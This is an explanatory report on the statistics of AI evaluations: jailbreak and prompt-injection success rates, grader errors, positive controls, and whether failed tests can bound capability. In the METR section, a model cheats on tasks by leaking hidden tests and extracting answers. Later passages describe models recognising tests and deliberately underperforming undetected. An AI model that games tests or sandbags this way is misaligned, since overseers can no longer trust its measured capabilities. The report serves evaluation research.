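Developers report tests of a new model in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and reports the results by number of attempts. Attackers can adjust their approach over several turns. When an attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attacker's success rate on this measure is coverage at k = n.

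The card gives an average for prompt injection, in which outside content contains instructions meant to redirect an agent. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. If attacks were independent and equally likely to work, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks would be 19% at the new rate and 98% at the old one. With 1,000 attacks, the chance at the new rate would be 88%. If a few attacks always worked and the rest never did, repeating the same attacks wouldn't raise the chance of at least one success. The average is consistent with either case.

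Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, gives both an average and a best case for simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and at least once on nine of ten long scenarios. Readers need the number of attempts per scenario to interpret the best-case figure, since solving nine scenarios within three attempts each would be more impressive than needing 30 attempts each.

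On Cybench, a set of security challenges, Anthropic made 30 attempts per challenge with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10 with Mythos Preview. Both models succeeded every time. For any one challenge, with 95% confidence, 30 successes out of 30 imply a success rate of at least 90%, but 10 out of 10 imply a rate of at least 74%.

Some system cards make claims about the most a model can do by comparing it with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also judged Claude Sonnet 5 much less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5, and chose Sonnet 5's safeguards on that basis. We can't tell from a claim about overall capability what a model can do at its best on a particular task. In the coding tests by Zeng and colleagues, the model with the lower average had two more tasks that it solved at least once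 than the other model did.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public disclosures and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between results. The review is preliminary, and the paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research lab.

Kaur's main example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the 1.2% is coverage at k = 5, and between four and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response.

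### How a maximum collects false successes

A grader that wrongly accepts 1% of failed runs has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success in 100 runs on an impossible task. On a benchmark where 40 of 100 tasks are impossible for the model, 100 runs per task would make about 25 of the impossible tasks look solved. Those errors would inflate measured coverage by about 25 points but the average score by only 0.4 points.

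A recorded success is more likely to be false when genuine successes are rarer. With the same grader, about half of the recorded successes are false if the model solves the task in 1% of runs, and about 10 in 11 are false if it does so in 0.1% of runs.

To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 100 runs, the grader's error rate would have to be below about 0.05%. Rechecking the recorded successes is usually easier, since there are few of them. If a second check independently catches 90% of false successes, the chance that one survives in 100 runs falls from 63% to about 10%. A second rating from the same AI grader is not an independent check.

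A model that looks for weaknesses in the test can produce false successes far more often than a careless grader does. METR (2026), a research non-profit, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) that the model completes half the time. It classifies a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

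METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent program. The model's estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR counts the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
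| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is well beyond the range the test can measure reliably. METR also believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

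Counting cheating as failure is cautious for an existence claim, which requires a genuine success. It is less cautious for a ceiling claim, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Suppose a model has no genuine successes in 60 runs but cheats in 20 of them. Counting all 60 as failures gives an upper bound of 4.9% on its success rate. Excluding the 20 runs with cheating raises the bound to 7.2%, and even this assumes the model is no more likely to cheat in runs where it could have succeeded honestly.

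METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on evidence other than METR's own runs. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

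### Whether failure can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set upper limits on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether a test has brought out its full ability. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a benchmark's buffer-overflow vulnerabilities to exploiting all of them. A new scaffold added the first 66 percentage points, and repeated attempts added only the last 29. No confidence bound calculated from runs with the old scaffold would have applied to the new one.

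They also argue that a model with some of the skills a task requires might learn the missing ones from information in its prompt. A model that fails every part of a dangerous task could therefore still be able to do the whole task.

The problem is less severe for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to perform. They can gain an advantage by testing versions without safety training or by training the model further on the task. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator has brought out, or it might deliberately hold back during tests.

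Kaur's reply is that a failure can still be evidence, and that its strength can be calculated. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial of the test succeeds with a model that has the capability, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds with a model that doesn't. After n independent failures, the odds that the model has the capability are multiplied by:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failure divides the odds that the model has the capability by nine, and two divide them by 81. An evaluator who started with even odds would then put the probability at about 1.2%. If q₀ were 85%, five failures would divide the odds by only 7.6. If q₁ and q₀ were equal, failures would provide no evidence, however often the test succeeded with capable models.

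This calculation requires more failures than a confidence bound does. With 95% confidence, 299 straight failures put a success rate below 1%, but they divide the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by only 4.5. Dividing those odds by ten takes 458 failures, and dividing them by 100 takes 915. Kaur calculates that for a rate below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 failures wouldn't halve its odds relative to a rate half as high.

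### Testing the test on a capable model

To measure q₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed with them.

AISI had no positive control for Cooling Tower in April 2026, because no model had completed it. When Mythos Preview failed, AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial control systems, the simulation's main subject, because it had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. The newer checkpoint later completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, which provided a control.

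Suppose another model fails Cooling Tower ten times under the same conditions. A model with a 30% success rate would do so 2.8% of the time, so the failures divide the odds that the new model matches the checkpoint, rather than having no chance of success, by about 35. But the checkpoint's true success rate is uncertain. If it is only 7%, the low end of its confidence interval, ten failures only halve the odds. More runs of the checkpoint would therefore strengthen conclusions about every model that AISI tests later.

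AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) includes positive controls in the same set of tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a harder attack simulation, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, a fault in the simulation could have explained the failures. More successful runs make the control stronger. Three successes in three runs imply a success rate of at least 37%, with 95% confidence, and ten in ten imply at least 74%.

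Kaur's formula also requires independent trials. An expert who tries 100 prompts and adjusts each one after seeing the last result has completed only one trial, because the prompts aren't independent. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure with a different person or random seed.

Even fresh starts may not be independent in the way the formula requires. A q₁ of 90% could mean that the test succeeds in nine out of ten trials with every capable model, or that it always succeeds with nine out of ten capable models and never with the tenth. If a model without the capability can't pass the test, five failures divide the odds that the model has the capability by 100,000 in the first case, but only by ten in the second, the same as a single failure. Repeated trials on one reference model can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator needs several reference models.

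A model may also behave differently from the control if it recognises the test and holds back. Kaur notes that the measured q₁ would then be too high, and the failures would be weaker evidence than the formula suggests. OpenAI reports that when its testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kaur accepts that failures are almost no evidence that a model is incapable under every possible method of testing, which is the claim Barnett and Thiergart reject. A positive control supports a narrower claim, that the model is less capable than a known reference under one procedure. That claim is useful for deciding whether a new model needs the same safeguards as an old one, but a better scaffold could still overturn any conclusion about what the model can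 do when other people use it.

### The best of several settings

Some best-case claims cover a list of prompts, tools or groups of users. To estimate the highest success rate on the list, an evaluator has to test settings that may turn out not to matter. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, ICML 2026) proves a lower bound on the number of runs this takes. Any method that estimates a model's error rate to within ε in each of m unrelated settings needs a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to m/ε².

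The proof gives each setting a success rate of either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε, chosen at random. Runs in one setting contain no information about the others, and telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² runs per setting. The bound still applies if the evaluator wants only the highest error rate, because any of the settings could have it. Swapping successes and failures gives the same bound for the highest success rate.

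For 20 settings and a margin of 10 percentage points, m/ε² is 2,000. The proof leaves out a constant factor, so this only indicates the scale of the minimum number of runs. If an evaluator tests each setting separately with 335 runs, or 6,700 in total, all 20 estimates are within 10 points of the true rates with 95% confidence. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many runs.

Fewer runs are enough when the settings overlap. For example, two groups of users might ask many of the same questions in different proportions. The evaluator can test a common mix of questions and weight each result by how often each group asks that question. Wu and colleagues show that, apart from a logarithmic term, a factor between 1 (identical settings) and m (settings with nothing in common) then replaces the factor m. This weighting doesn't help with 20 different wordings of a prompt, because no run with one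 wording is also a run with another.

An evaluator can often avoid the bound by making an existence claim instead, which needs only one success in one setting. To claim that the success rate is below 5% in all 20 settings, she needs 59 straight failures in each, or 1,180 in total. She doesn't need extra runs per setting to allow for testing 20 of them, because if any setting has a success rate of 5% or more, that setting alone has at most a 5% chance of producing 59 straight failures.

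### Runs and reporting for each kind of claim

The thresholds below are for 95% confidence and independent runs.

| Claim | Runs and conditions needed | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task at least sometimes | One verified success under any stated condition | The condition, the total number of attempts and how the evaluator verified the success |
| The model solves a given share of tasks at least once in k runs | At least k runs per task under one condition; about 4k for an average over hundreds of tasks, and 10k or more for a single task | k, the number of runs and the number of successes on each task |
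| The best score is in the top 5% of the model's scores | 59 runs under one condition | Every score, and any server, session or other cause that the runs shared |
| One model succeeds more often than another | More than 40 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 60% | Both counts, the exact model versions and the budget for each |
| The success rate is below 1% under one condition | 299 failures out of 299 | The condition, including the token budget; how many runs involved cheating; how often the grader rejects correct work |
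| The average success rate across prompts of one kind is below 5% | 59 randomly drawn prompts with one run each, all failures | How the evaluator drew the prompts |
| The success rate is below 5% in each of 20 settings | 59 failures out of 59 in every setting, 1,180 in total | The list of settings and the results for each |
| The highest success rate among 20 settings is known to within 10 points | 335 runs in each setting are enough | The list of settings and the results for each |
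| The model lacks a capability that a reference model has | The same test on both models; ten failures divide the odds by 35 if the reference succeeds in 30% of runs | Success counts for both models, and any sign that the new model recognised the test |
| Nobody could get the model to do the task | No number of runs is enough | The evidence other than failed tests |
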